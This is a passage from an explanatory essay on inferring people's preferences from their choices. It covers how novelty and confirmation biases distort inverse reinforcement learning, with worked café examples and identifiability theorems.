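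Lamberson and Soroka (2018), in *A Model of Attentiveness to Outlying News*, argue that bad news gets so much attention partly because it is usually more "outlying", or further from what people expect, than good news. The bias towards bad news should therefore change as expectations do. After months of layoffs, for example, a good jobs report may stand out more than another bad one. Lamberson and Soroka explore this with simulations and with data on the American economy, media coverage of it and the public's economic expectations. Abdelzaher, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *The Paradox of Information Access*, describe seeking surprising news as an efficient way to learn, because people don't put effort into what they already know. They offer this as a simplifying hypothesis about people who have too much to read, and don't test it on anyone's choices.

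A preference for outlying opinions can mean a preference for surprising ones or for extreme ones. These differ for a committed extremist, who expects extreme posts and may find a moderate one the most surprising in the feed. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), whose paper on online opinion has the same title as the article by Abdelzaher and colleagues, measure distance from neutral, so under their formula that moderate post would be the least outlying.

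### The novelty bonus

The evidence about choice is firmer, and there is a model for it. The model adds a novelty bonus to the value of an option that the person has seldom or never encountered. Programmers used such bonuses to make artificial learners try unfamiliar options before psychologists began looking for them in people.

In the simplest version of the bonus, a learner starts with an expectation Q_f for a familiar option and a higher one, Q_n, for a new option, then revises both by a fraction α of each prediction error. With α = 0.2, each cup of a new drink removes a fifth of what remains of its initial advantage, so about a third is left after five cups. In another version, the learner receives the bonus as an extra reward whenever it encounters something rare. Viteri and colleagues analyse a bonus of 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of earlier encounters. This bonus is 1 at the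 first encounter, 0.5 at the fourth and 0.1 at the hundredth.

The two versions differ most when a familiar action leads to unfamiliar results. Suppose the man has ordered "barista's choice" a hundred times and still gets something different nearly every time. If newness gives only a head start, the order will have lost its appeal long ago unless the drinks are good. If each rare drink brings an extra reward, he may keep ordering it for as long as the barista keeps making rare drinks.

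Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) ran an early human test of the head start in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*. Fifteen adults made 300 choices among four landscape photographs. Each photograph had a fixed chance of paying £1, about one in three on average, and participants could learn that chance only by choosing the photograph. Occasionally another photograph replaced one of the four. Before the game, the researchers had shown participants half of the photographs several times without any payoff. Familiar and unfamiliar photographs therefore entered the game with the same prospects, and participants knew equally little about what either kind would pay.

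Participants in the study by Wittmann and colleagues favoured unfamiliar photographs. In the fitted model, they initially expected 41 pence from a new photograph and 37 pence from a familiar one, a novelty bonus of about 4 pence. Individual bonuses ranged from −17% to +53% of the value of a familiar photograph, so some people avoided new photographs. An observer who assumed the average bonus for everyone would misjudge many of them. Wittmann and colleagues suggest that the brain uses an unfamiliar appearance as a proxy for real uncertainty. This shortcut usually works outside the laboratory, but it fails when a manufacturer sells the same product in new packaging.

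### Exploring a region with nothing in it

Each choice in that experiment led directly to a payoff. Modirshanechi and colleagues instead studied how people explore when a reward is many steps away, and whether randomness distracts them as it does artificial agents that seek novelty. Their environment had 61 states, each shown as an image on a screen. Three were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Six formed a path to the goals, two were traps from which people had to return to the start of the path, and the other 50 made up a random region.

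Participants moved by clicking one of three disks under each image. At the fourth image on the path, one disk led to a random image in the region. Inside the region, two disks led to another random image and the third led back to the path. The region contained no goal and no shortcut. The researchers set up the disks so that everyone would enter the region at least once, and kept the exit disk the same throughout so that nobody would get trapped.

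The 63 participants saw the three goals with their values and were asked to search for a goal five times, each search being one episode. They would receive the sum of the values of the goals they found. The analysis covers 57 of them, because two did not finish and four took over three times as many actions as their group's average. Participants didn't know that the path almost always led to the same goal, with a chance of about one in a hundred million of reaching either of the others. That goal was worth 2 francs for 21 of the 57, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17.

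After the first episode, the 4-franc group knew they had found the best goal. Their pay depended only on the goals they reached, so exploring further could not earn them more. Some of them kept returning to the random region anyway. They were probably not just lost. When the researchers asked participants after the last episode to draw the links between images, at least 75% drew each link on the route from the traps to the end of the path, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole route. This doesn't prove that they already knew the way in the second episode, though. Wandering also took time but did not reduce their pay, so they lost little by doing it.

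The 2-franc group had good reason to search, since two better goals existed somewhere. They searched longer than the other groups and spent more of their time in the random region. They took about as many actions in the fifth episode as in the second, although they had less to learn from each visit to the region. This counts against information gain as the explanation, because simulated learners that seek information gain explore the region less over time. The evidence that search length stayed constant is moderate, since the data were only 3.7 times as likely if it stayed the same as if it changed. People may also have kept searching out of hope, since no number of failed searches can prove that a better goal isn't there.

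Novelty lasts longer than information gain in the random region because visits there are spread over 50 images. Suppose someone has taken 300 steps, 100 of them in the random region and 200 spread evenly over the eight other images. She has seen each random image about twice and each of the others 25 times. The random images are about 3.1 bits more novel than the rest, and the gap will remain as long as she keeps dividing her time this way.

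To compare the possible motives directly, Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four models to the choices. Three of them calculate one set of long-run values for money, Q_ext, and another for an internal reward, Q_int, and combine them in a version of the noisy-rational formula:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β_ext Q_ext(s,a) + β_int Q_int(s,a))

The internal reward was novelty in one model, surprise in another and information gain in the third. The fourth model had no internal reward, and explored only because its initial value estimates for untried actions were high. After the first episode, the two weights could differ between the groups, so every model with an internal reward could account for the 2-franc group's higher hopes.

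The researchers fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the others. The novelty model best explained most people's choices, with information gain second, and it also came first within each of the three groups. The researchers then simulated participants with each fitted model and compared the simulated and real choices on 43 statistics. The novelty model again matched the real choices most closely. It predicted over 40% of individual choices in the first episode and over 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. On simulated data, the method could tell the four models apart with about as many participants as the experiment had.

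This is good evidence that novelty describes the search better than its rivals do, but weaker evidence about how people were thinking. The novelty model has 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues regard it more as a summary of the data than as a theory of how people think. They also leave open whether the result extends to curiosity without a goal. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) presents a different view from cognitive science, that people are motivated mainly by how fast their uncertainty falls. People motivated this way should have lost interest in the random region.

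### New but not uncertain

At the café, a new drink is also of unknown quality, so a liking for newness and a wish to learn how good the drink is lead to the same orders. Nussenbaum and colleagues separated the two motives in a game for 122 people aged 8 to 27. Players looked for coins hidden by a series of creatures, with 15 turns for each. Each creature used three hiding places. After the first creature, two of the three were familiar and one was new. Players knew that the chances of finding a coin started afresh with each creature, so the familiar places were at first as uncertain as the new one.

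When two places had nearly the same expected payoff, players chose the more novel one 58.7% of the time but the more uncertain one only 46.2% of the time. The preference for novelty was about equally strong at all ages, but the dislike of uncertainty grew with age, and adults chose the more uncertain place on 41.9% of these turns. Children had no clear preference about uncertainty, though they took longer over uncertain choices, so they had noticed it. In the best model for adolescents and adults, uncertainty puts people off less when the option is unfamiliar. This would explain how someone can avoid uncertainty and still try new things.

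Avoiding uncertainty may have been sensible in this game, because 15 turns leave little time to use what one learns. *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* (Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, 2012) found a similar split in a task with real losses. Its 62 participants chose among six options whose payoffs sometimes switched between good and bad without warning. People avoided options they knew little about but were drawn to options that had probably just changed. Adding the avoidance to a model that already included the attraction improved the fit for 82% of participants. In simulations, a learner with both tendencies earned the most. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts call the attraction novelty seeking, but they measure probable change rather than rarity.

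An observer who explains the man's orders with a single bonus for the unknown could therefore conclude that the man likes not knowing what he will get, when he may dislike it and order the new drink anyway.

### A means, a mistake or a pleasure

Novelty does affect choice, and a formula can describe the effect, but it is less clear what this implies about what the man wants. He may order new drinks to find a favourite. If he values newness no more than the information it gives him, he has no novelty bias. Or he may keep expecting too much of new drinks, and would be happier with the flat white he already likes. Or he may enjoy having something new, in which case newness belongs in his reward function. A friend who knew the answer would tell him which drinks are good in the first case, steer him back to the flat white in the second, and keep bringing him new drinks in the third. His orders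 alone can't show which explanation is right, but experiments lend some support to each.

If newness is a means to information, people should seek it more when they can use what they learn. Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, had participants pick apples from trees, with either one pick or six. People chose the tree they knew nothing about more often on the first of six picks than when they had only one. Enjoyment of newness alone would not explain this difference, since it would not depend on how many picks were left. People also lose interest in a new option as they learn about it. Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, introduced new pictures into a betting game and classed 58% of choices as exploratory just after a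 new picture arrived, but only 31% by the end of its run. Part of this fall comes from their method, because they stopped counting a picture as worth exploring once people had tried it enough.

Seeking novelty can also be a good rule for people who aren't thinking about gaining information. In the earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues, 12 people had to find a goal at the end of a path of seven images, with traps along the way. Because people kept falling into the traps, the images they had seen least were nearest the goal. They reached the goal after 118 actions on average, whereas random clicking would have taken about 10,000.

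The case for calling novelty-seeking a mistake rests on people who pursue novelty when it can't benefit them. Wittmann's participants paid extra for photographs that were new only in appearance, and some of the 4-franc group returned to a region that offered them nothing. The clearest loss appears in an experiment by Gershman and Niv, described in *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*. People could choose an option that gave a reward half the time or a new option in a setting where experience suggested a 20% chance of reward. They chose the new one in more than 40% of trials. Random slips would account for some of those choices. The rest look like mistakes if the participants wanted only the reward, as the experimenters assumed. But a participant who found the familiar option dull might not agree that she had lost anything.

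Games without a prize provide evidence that people enjoy exploring for its own sake. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), adults and children aged 8 to 12 played a game resembling Minecraft for up to 20 minutes, with no objective and no visible score. Adults took over 2,700 actions on average and children over 1,300. There was no reward to find, so it is hard to explain all this activity as a search for reward or as a mistake that lost them one. It is less clear that they enjoyed the newness itself. Adults who got further in the game had visited a wider variety of situations and tried more untested actions, but they had also gained more control over what happened. Children who talked to themselves more about goals got further, so some of the pleasure may have come from aims they had set themselves.

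## What goes wrong when the bias is ignored, and what a correct model recovers

Whoever invents an example decides what the person in it really wants. The example can therefore show whether an observer who ignores a bias reaches false conclusions about what that person wants, and whether knowing the exact formula for the bias leads the observer to true ones.

### Two machines that are equally good

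Suppose the café replaces its barista with two machines. Each morning the coffee machine fills a cup with probability one half and otherwise gives nothing, and the tea machine does the same with tea. The woman may press only one button, but a display shows her what both machines did. Either drink is worth 1 to her and getting nothing is worth 0, so each machine is worth 0.5 on average. Her learning rate is 0.3 for outcomes that confirm her latest choice and 0.1 for outcomes that count against it.

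These rates are realistic. Palminteri and colleagues measure confirmation bias on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means that a person ignores all unwelcome outcomes. The woman's rates put her at 0.5. In their experiment where participants saw both outcomes, the less biased half averaged 0.36 and the more biased half averaged 0.72.

Suppose she is in the habit of choosing coffee. Her expectation Q of the coffee machine stops drifting when the average rise after a full cup equals the average fall after an empty one:

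½ × 0.3 × (1 − Q) = ½ × 0.1 × Q

This gives Q = 0.75. For the tea machine, which she didn't choose, the rates swap places:

½ × 0.1 × (1 − Q) = ½ × 0.3 × Q

This gives Q = 0.25. The two machines she has watched are identical, but she expects three times as much from one as from the other. Under the noisy-rational formula with β = 5, she presses the coffee button with probability 1/(1 + exp(−5 × 0.5)), or 92%.

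The derivation assumes that she presses the coffee button every morning. On the 8% of mornings when she picks tea, the bias favours tea. Allowing for those mornings, the two expectations settle nearer 0.68 and 0.32, and she chooses coffee about 86% of the time. Luck also moves her expectations around these averages, and a long run of empty coffee cups could lead her to choose mostly tea. The calculations below use the simpler figures of 0.75, 0.25 and 92%.

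Now suppose an observer watches her, knowing that β is 5 and that both machines work half the time. He assumes that she knows it too. If c is the worth of a cup of coffee and t the worth of a cup of tea, he expects the logarithm of her odds on coffee to be

5 × (0.5c − 0.5t) = 2.5(c − t)

At 92% the log odds are 2.5, so he concludes that coffee is worth 1 more to her than tea, when in fact she values them equally.

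Watching for longer makes him surer of this. After 100 mornings the standard error of his estimate is about 0.15, and after 1,000 it is about 0.05, but the estimate stays near 1. It doesn't depend on β either, as long as he knows β, because a more reliable chooser produces more lopsided orders and he allows for that. With these machines his error depends only on the bias ratio b, the confirming rate divided by the disconfirming one:

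inferred difference = 2(b − 1)/(b + 1)

A ratio of 3 gives 1, a ratio of 2 gives 0.67, and a ratio of 9 gives 1.6.

The error matters once one machine is better than the other. Suppose the coffee machine wears out and works only 30% of the time. The observer multiplies 0.3 by 2, gets 0.6, compares it with 0.5 for tea, and recommends coffee. She would actually get 0.3 from coffee and 0.5 from tea. He would keep recommending coffee until the coffee machine worked less than a quarter of the time.

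### What an observer who knows the learning rates recovers

An observer who knows the two learning rates can work out what her expectations would be for any pair of worths. In the coffee habit they settle at 0.75c and 0.25t, so her orders imply that

5 × (0.75c − 0.25t) = 2.5, or 0.75c − 0.25t = 0.5

If the observer takes tea to be worth 1, the equation makes coffee worth 1 as well, which is correct.

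But the observer had to get the worth of tea from another source. The same equation holds if coffee is worth 0.8 and tea 0.4, and also if coffee is worth 1.2 and tea 1.6. With correct beliefs, she should prefer coffee in the first case and tea in the second. So the observer can know exactly how she is biased and still not know which drink would suit her better.

A change of habit supplies the missing information. Suppose the coffee machine breaks down for a month and she gets used to tea. When both machines are working again she presses the tea button 92% of the time, so

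0.75t − 0.25c = 0.5

Only c = 1 and t = 1 satisfy both equations. The observer no longer has to fix either worth in advance.

The second habit also helps the observer who assumes her beliefs are correct, but less. From the coffee months he infers that coffee is worth 1 more than tea to her, and from the tea months he infers the reverse. He may decide that her tastes have changed. If he insists on one set of tastes for the whole period, he correctly infers a difference of zero, but then he has to predict that she chooses either drink with equal probability each morning. That doesn't explain months of nearly unbroken coffee followed by months of nearly unbroken tea.

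In practice her expectations would never exactly equal their averages, but an observer with the right model could follow them cup by cup. For each candidate pair of worths, he would run the learning rule through the outcomes on the display, calculate how likely she was to place each of her actual orders, and favour the pairs that made those orders most likely.

### A new café

Ignoring a novelty bonus can reverse the inferred order of someone's preferences. Suppose a visit to the man's usual café is worth 0.6 to him and a visit to a newly opened one is worth 0.5. He judges both correctly, but adds a bonus of 0.3 to the new one when he chooses, so he compares 0.8 with 0.6. With β = 5, he goes to the new café with probability 1/(1 + exp(−5 × 0.2)), or 73%. Without the bonus, he would go there 38% of the time.

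An observer who ignores the bonus and knows that the old café is worth 0.6 to the person choosing infers that the new one is worth 0.8. A friend who acted on this would book tables at the worse café. An observer who knows about the bonus subtracts 0.3 and gets the correct value, 0.5.

This correction is simpler than the one for confirmation bias because the novelty bonus is a fixed amount added to the café's worth. It is right only if the bonus is a mistake rather than pleasure the man takes in newness.

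### Corrections for other biases

Researchers have tried bias-aware inference on several other systematic errors. Evans and colleagues wrote a program that simulates how a person with given tastes, beliefs, discounting and randomness would walk to lunch, then used it to infer those traits from an observed walk. The program starts with a grid of possible people, all equally likely, and raises the probability of those who would probably have taken that walk. It infers the person's tastes and errors together, so nobody has to measure the bias beforehand.

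People who discount future rewards inconsistently may be naive or sophisticated planners. A walker who sets out for the vegetarian café but gives in to doughnuts on the way is naive, because she doesn't foresee the temptation. A sophisticated planner foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid it. Given the naive walk and the fact that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants, the program infers that she either chooses very erratically or is a naive planner. If she is naive, her walk limits how strongly she can prefer the café. It must be worth more to her than doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not much more, or she would have resisted them.

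These examples involved no real preferences to check against, so Evans and colleagues compared their program's inferences with human judgements. They showed 50 people the three trips described earlier, two of which ended in doughnuts, and 54% judged that the walker preferred the vegetarian café. The program gave this a probability of 59%, but the human figure has a margin of error of 7 points and could as easily be an even split. People's explanations provide better support. After seeing earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café, 120 people rated possible explanations for a single later trip, and they found giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, the most plausible. Another 71 people, who knew nothing about the walker, wrote their own explanations, and the three most common kinds were also the three that the program ranked highest. This is evidence that the program's inferences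 resemble people's, but not that people's are correct, and Evans and colleagues call for other standards of success.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

The coffee drinker's error comes from the way she learns, so research on demonstrators who learn is closer to her case. Standard IRL assumes that a person's policy stays the same. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, examined what happens when it changes as the person learns. In their simplest example, someone chooses between two actions, each of which leads to an apple or a banana. In one version, both fruits are equally likely whichever action she takes. If she already knows this, she chooses at random, and her choices carry no information about her tastes. If she is still learning, she tends to repeat an action that has just brought her the fruit she likes and to abandon one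 that hasn't. An observer who sees which fruit she gets can therefore infer her taste from how her choices change.

Giles and Chan then simulated walkers on a grid of 25 squares with two prizes, each worth between 0 and 4. This gave 25 possible reward functions, so an observer with no evidence would give the true one a probability of 4%. After 181 walks by a simulated learner, an observer who wrongly assumed a fixed policy gave it a probability barely above 4%. An observer with the right model of learning did much better. When the walkers chose fairly randomly (β = 2), this observer could learn even more from a learner than from a walker with a fixed policy. When they chose more reliably (β = 10), the walker with a fixed policy was more informative.

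The mistaken observer improved with time because the learner's behaviour gradually approached what the observer expected. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before their demonstrations are recorded. Practice would help the coffee drinker less, because her expectations have already settled and are wrong. The learners in these simulations gave good and bad outcomes the same weight, so further experience usually corrected their estimates.

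*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) states what a learner's estimates must do for a simple method to work. The learner is noisily rational, and an observer sees only her choices. The observer fixes the sum of the values in advance, then looks for the values that match how often she has chosen each option. This recovers the reward function if her estimates approach the truth fast enough for her total error to grow more slowly than the number of choices. The coffee drinker fails this condition because her expectation of each machine stays wrong by 0.25, so her total error grows in step with the number of mornings. The first observer also arrived at a difference of 1 by matching frequencies.

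Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider an observer who knows only that the learner's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. This observer can at most identify the best action, but can't reliably tell how much better it is than the others.

A biased learner may never meet even that weaker condition. Biechy and colleagues model someone who explains away more of her failures as she becomes surer of her beliefs. They prove that, for some starting beliefs, she has a positive probability of staying with a worse option forever. In their four-option simulation, the biased learner had missed out on 17 times as much reward as an unbiased one by the thousandth choice. An observer who waits for such a person to finish learning could therefore just record her making the same mistake for longer.

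### Why a bias can add information

Chan and colleagues found that a person's mistakes can make her wants easier to infer if the observer has an exact model of those mistakes. They simulated people with various errors in 20 small random worlds, where each person had one of 64 possible reward functions. For every type of error except one, there was some strength at which the observer learned more from 30 actions than he did from those of a perfectly rational person. Optimists were the most informative. The exception was an error based on prospect theory, in which each further increase in a gain or loss matters less to people, and losses may matter more than gains.

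The comparison uses each error at its most helpful strength, and many other strengths made inference worse. Part of the advantage also comes from using perfect rationality as the baseline. A perfectly rational person who prefers coffee to tea orders coffee every day, whether she likes it slightly more or far more, so her orders show only which drink she prefers. Someone who chooses noisily sometimes orders tea, but less often the more she prefers coffee. Chan and colleagues prove that in some situations perfectly rational choices carry no information about the reward, while a noisily rational policy identifies it completely.

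In another example, a simulated driver has to merge into traffic, and an observer tries to infer which of four reward functions she has. The functions differ partly in how much she cares about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. The shortsighted driver's behaviour therefore split the four possibilities into two groups, giving the observer about 0.70 of the 1.39 units of information needed to identify the reward function with certainty. The seven-step driver's behaviour gave 0.004 units.

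Chan and colleagues measure this with mutual information, which is the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty about the reward once he knows the policy:

I(reward; policy) = H(reward) − H(reward | policy)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one possibility remains. If an error makes people with different wants behave differently where they would otherwise behave alike, the last term shrinks and the information grows. An error that makes them behave alike destroys information that no model can recover.

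If the coffee drinker had correct beliefs, her orders at these two machines would depend only on c − t, so an observer could never learn how much either drink was worth compared with an empty cup. Because she was biased, he could learn both values from her orders, first under one habit and then under the other. But the bias also made her orders so lopsided that each one was less informative. If the observer already knows that tea is worth 1, after 100 mornings he can estimate coffee's value with a standard error of about 0.08 for an unbiased person and 0.10 for her.

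Extra information helps an observer only if he has a suitable model. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased people as noisily rational, he often did worse than if he had kept his initial guess. Suppose a walker sees only a few steps ahead and heads for a small prize nearby, unaware of a larger one further off. An observer who assumes she considered both concludes that the distant prize can't be worth much more to her than the near one.

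No experiment described here tests a correction for confirmation bias or novelty bias. Evans and colleagues modelled false beliefs but not how people come to hold them. Giles and Chan's learners had no bias in their learning rates, and Chan and colleagues simulated errors in planning. Banerjee and colleagues simulated drivers with biases in attention, using real road scenes recorded by Waymo. The results show that correcting for a known error can work, at least in simulation. For confirmation and novelty bias, the case for correction rests on arithmetic like that in the machine and café examples.

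### When the right model still leaves two answers

An observer with the right model and unlimited data sometimes still can't recover the reward. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove this for people who discount the future inconsistently. Their example is someone who can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she enjoys the benefits afterwards. She divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t.

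Suppose buying the membership is worth −1 to her, exercising −16, the benefits 30 and going home 0. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers buying to going home. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers going home to exercising. If she doesn't foresee her change of mind, she tends to buy the membership and then not use it.

A woman with quite different wants can behave in exactly the same way:

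| | Buying | Exercising | Benefits | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant exerciser | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Happy member | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The happy member likes having a membership and gets little out of exercise. For her, buying the membership and going straight home is worth 1, and exercising once she is there is worth −1.5 + 1/2 = −1. Buying is therefore worth 1 more than not buying, and exercising is worth 1 less than not exercising. These differences are the same for the reluctant exerciser, so the noisy-rational formula gives both women the same choice probabilities.

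With a steady discount factor of 0.9, exercising at the gym is worth −16 + 27 = 11 to the reluctant exerciser and −1.5 + 0.9 = −0.6 to the happy member. A friend who wanted to correct their inconsistency should therefore push the reluctant exerciser to exercise and leave the happy member alone, but the friend can't tell from their behaviour at this gym which is which.

Skalse and Abate show that this problem arises in nearly all situations that must end within a limited number of steps. For every reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but calls for different actions under steady discounting, unless the steady discount factor happens to match the person's own discounting over the first step. The proof concerns behaviour in one setting, so evidence from another might still help. For example, if the gym closed its exercise room but kept selling memberships, only the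 happy member would have a reason to buy one.

The theorem is about discounting and doesn't prove anything about confirmation or novelty bias. But the coffee drinker's first habit created the same problem for the observer. Her orders determined the value of 0.75c − 0.25t, while advice about which machine to use depends on c − t. In both examples, the observer can infer one combination of wants from the biased behaviour but needs a different one to remove the bias.

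### Drinks she no longer tries

A person's choices also contain little information about things she has given up. The machines avoided this problem by displaying both outcomes, which an ordinary café doesn't do. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, studied an observer who sees which options a learner tries, but not how they turn out. They proved that, for outcomes between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee an average error below

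1/(16√n)

where n is the number of times the learner can be expected to try the option. This holds even if the observer knows her learning rule exactly. To halve the limit, she would have to try the option four times as often.

An efficient learner soon tries inferior options only rarely. With standard methods, the number of further attempts grows only with the logarithm of time, so the limit falls by less than a third between her thousandth choice and her millionth. Guo and colleagues also show that her early choices can be very informative. If she gives up on tea after three cups, it probably seemed much worse than coffee, and if she keeps going back to it for months, the two must have seemed close. But if she samples both drinks at random for a fixed period and then commits to the better one, her choices reveal only which drink seemed better. For two common families of learning rules,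 Guo and colleagues built estimators that are as accurate as the limit allows.

Confirmation bias can shorten this informative period by leading her to settle on a favourite early. Novelty bias has a mixed effect. The man who orders from the board provides evidence about many drinks, but if he tries each only once or twice, n stays small for all of them.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) shows that even her beliefs become hard to recover once one option dominates. The noisy-rational formula illustrates why. With β = 5, if an observer measures her share of coffee orders as 50.5% when it is really 50%, his estimate of the gap between her expectations is off by 0.004. If he measures 99.5% when the share is really 99%, the same half-point error puts his estimate off by 0.14. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the period when the learner still chooses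 each option reasonably often.

### Evidence the observer did not see

The observer who corrected for the woman's learning rates also knew that each machine worked half the time, and he needed both to infer her preferences. Suppose he again sees her order coffee 92% of the time, and knows that tea is worth 1 to her and that the tea machine works half the time, but has never seen the coffee machine's record. If the coffee machine worked 30% of the time, her expectation of it would settle at 0.5625c, where c is what a cup of coffee is worth to her, and he should conclude that c is 1.33. If it worked 70% of the time, her expectation would settle at 0.875c, and c would be 0.86. Without the coffee machine's record, he can't tell from her orders whether she values coffee more or less than tea.

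Petriconi and colleagues accept this limit and try to recover only the learner's beliefs, meaning how much better she thinks one option is than another. They argue that without additional information, an observer can learn nothing else about the rewards from her actions. In the example, the observer can calculate the gap of 0.5 between her expectations from her orders if he knows β. To work out from that gap what the drinks are worth to her, he also needs to know what the machines gave her. A company with only her order history would lack this information, which a friend standing beside her each morning would have seen on the display.

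## Whether choices can tell a bias from a preference

The observer could correct for the coffee drinker's learning rates only because the example supplied them. With a real person, he would have to infer both her biases and her preferences from the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this is possible under ideal conditions, where the observer knows how the environment works and can predict what the person will do in every situation. If he still can't separate her biases from her preferences, watching her for longer won't help, because he can already predict her behaviour.

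### Any want fits any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for every reward function R and every policy π, there is a planner p such that

p(R) = π

To prove this, let p be a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. The coffee drinker may love coffee, love tea or want to stay thirsty, and in each case some planner would produce exactly the orders she places. An observer who reasons with probabilities has the same difficulty. To work out how likely her orders would be if she loved tea, he has to average over planners, which requires deciding beforehand how plausible each one is.

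This problem differs from the usual ambiguity in IRL. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between finding a reward function under a given model of behaviour and learning the model and the reward function together. When the model is given, watching someone in more settings can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities can determine a person's rewards up to a constant. If the observer doesn't know how the person plans, extra settings may not help at all, because a planner that ignores the reward function fits the behaviour in all of them.

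This could be costly for someone who wants to help. In reinforcement learning, regret means the shortfall from the best possible result:

regret of π under R = value of the best policy under R − value of π under R

Suppose every drink is worth between −1 and 1 to the woman, and a friend who knows nothing about her preferences must bring her coffee or tea. His regret is largest, at 2, if he brings a drink worth −1 when the other is worth 1. He can keep his expected regret to at most 1 by tossing a coin. With ten drinks, picking at random is safest, but his expected regret could still be 1.8. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that for any policy, some reward function makes the regret at least half of the maximum. The friend can't rule out such a bad result while every reward function remains possible, though the theorem doesn't imply that it is likely.

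### Why simplicity does not help

Most of the planners that the first theorem allows are absurd, so it is natural to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails because some absurd explanations are also very simple. They give three examples, which they call degenerate:

- **An indifferent planner with a reward of zero for everything.** The woman wants nothing, and her planner produces her usual orders regardless.
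- **A greedy planner with a reward for whatever she does.** The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. She gets 1 for doing what she does anyway and 0 for anything else, so she never makes a mistake.
- **The greedy pair with both signs reversed.** The planner takes the action with the lowest reward, and she gets −1 for doing what she does. She hates every order she places.

A friend who believed the indifferent planner described her would think it made no difference what he brought her. If he believed the greedy planner described her, he would never correct her, and if he believed the reversed one did, he would try to stop her from doing anything she chose.

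Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. If a planner and reward function fit the woman's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function computes that behaviour. The instruction to do this is short, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each degenerate pair comes close to this minimum because it needs only a description of the behaviour and a few more symbols. The sign reversal also works on the true pair. If her real planner is p and her real reward function is R, a planner that reverses the sign of every reward before passing it to p produces the same behaviour from −R and takes only slightly longer to describe.

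These results are proven only for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest value take little code. One could design a language in which the character 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but how to define a reasonable language is an open problem. They therefore call their claims about human behaviour semi-formal.

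The proofs also show only that the degenerate pairs are within some number of symbols of the simplest pair, not that they are simpler than the true one. This matters because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves the probability for each extra bit. If the true pair were the simplest and a degenerate pair were 20 bits longer, the true pair would be about a million times as probable. To conclude that simplicity favours the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true pair to be much more complex than the simplest, which they present only as an informal conjecture.

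They support this claim by pointing to how much detail a true account of someone's biases would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that people disagree about what is rational, so a reasonable account must include judgements that the behaviour doesn't determine. Finally, people have searched for a very long time for a simple way to separate wants from errors and haven't found one.

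These arguments make it likely that the true pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If people act as they do because a planner works on their wants, the shortest program for their behaviour may itself contain both. The degenerate pairs would then contain them too, and be slightly longer than the true pair. Nobody has settled whether this is so. But even if the true pair is the simplest, its sign-reversed version is only a few symbols longer, so simplicity gives little reason to believe that people want what they seek.

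Other measures of simplicity don't clearly help. If the observer also counts running time, the indifferent planner still does well, because it takes no longer to run than the behaviour. The observer could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a combination of them could still meet this requirement, by using the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in the rest.

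### A bonus or a taste

The theorems allow planners that nobody would propose, but for novelty bias the two rival explanations are both quite ordinary. Let N(a) be how new option a is, and b the strength of the novelty bonus. A noisily rational person whose planner adds the bonus to her reward R chooses according to

P(a) ∝ exp(β [R(a) + b N(a)])

Someone whose planner has no novelty bonus, but whose reward function is R′(a) = R(a) + b N(a), makes choices according to the same formula. In the earlier example, the man's usual café was worth 0.6 to him and the new one 0.5, with a novelty bonus of 0.3. He goes to the new café 73% of the time whether the 0.3 is an error in his planning or pleasure he takes in newness.

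The two explanations match exactly for a single choice, but choices made in advance can distinguish some versions of them. Suppose he has to book on Monday for Friday. If newness attracts him only when he is at the door, he compares 0.6 with 0.5 on Monday and usually books his old café. If he enjoys newness, he compares 0.6 with 0.8 and usually books the new one. However, booking the new café wouldn't prove that he enjoys newness, since he might make the same error whenever he imagines a new place.

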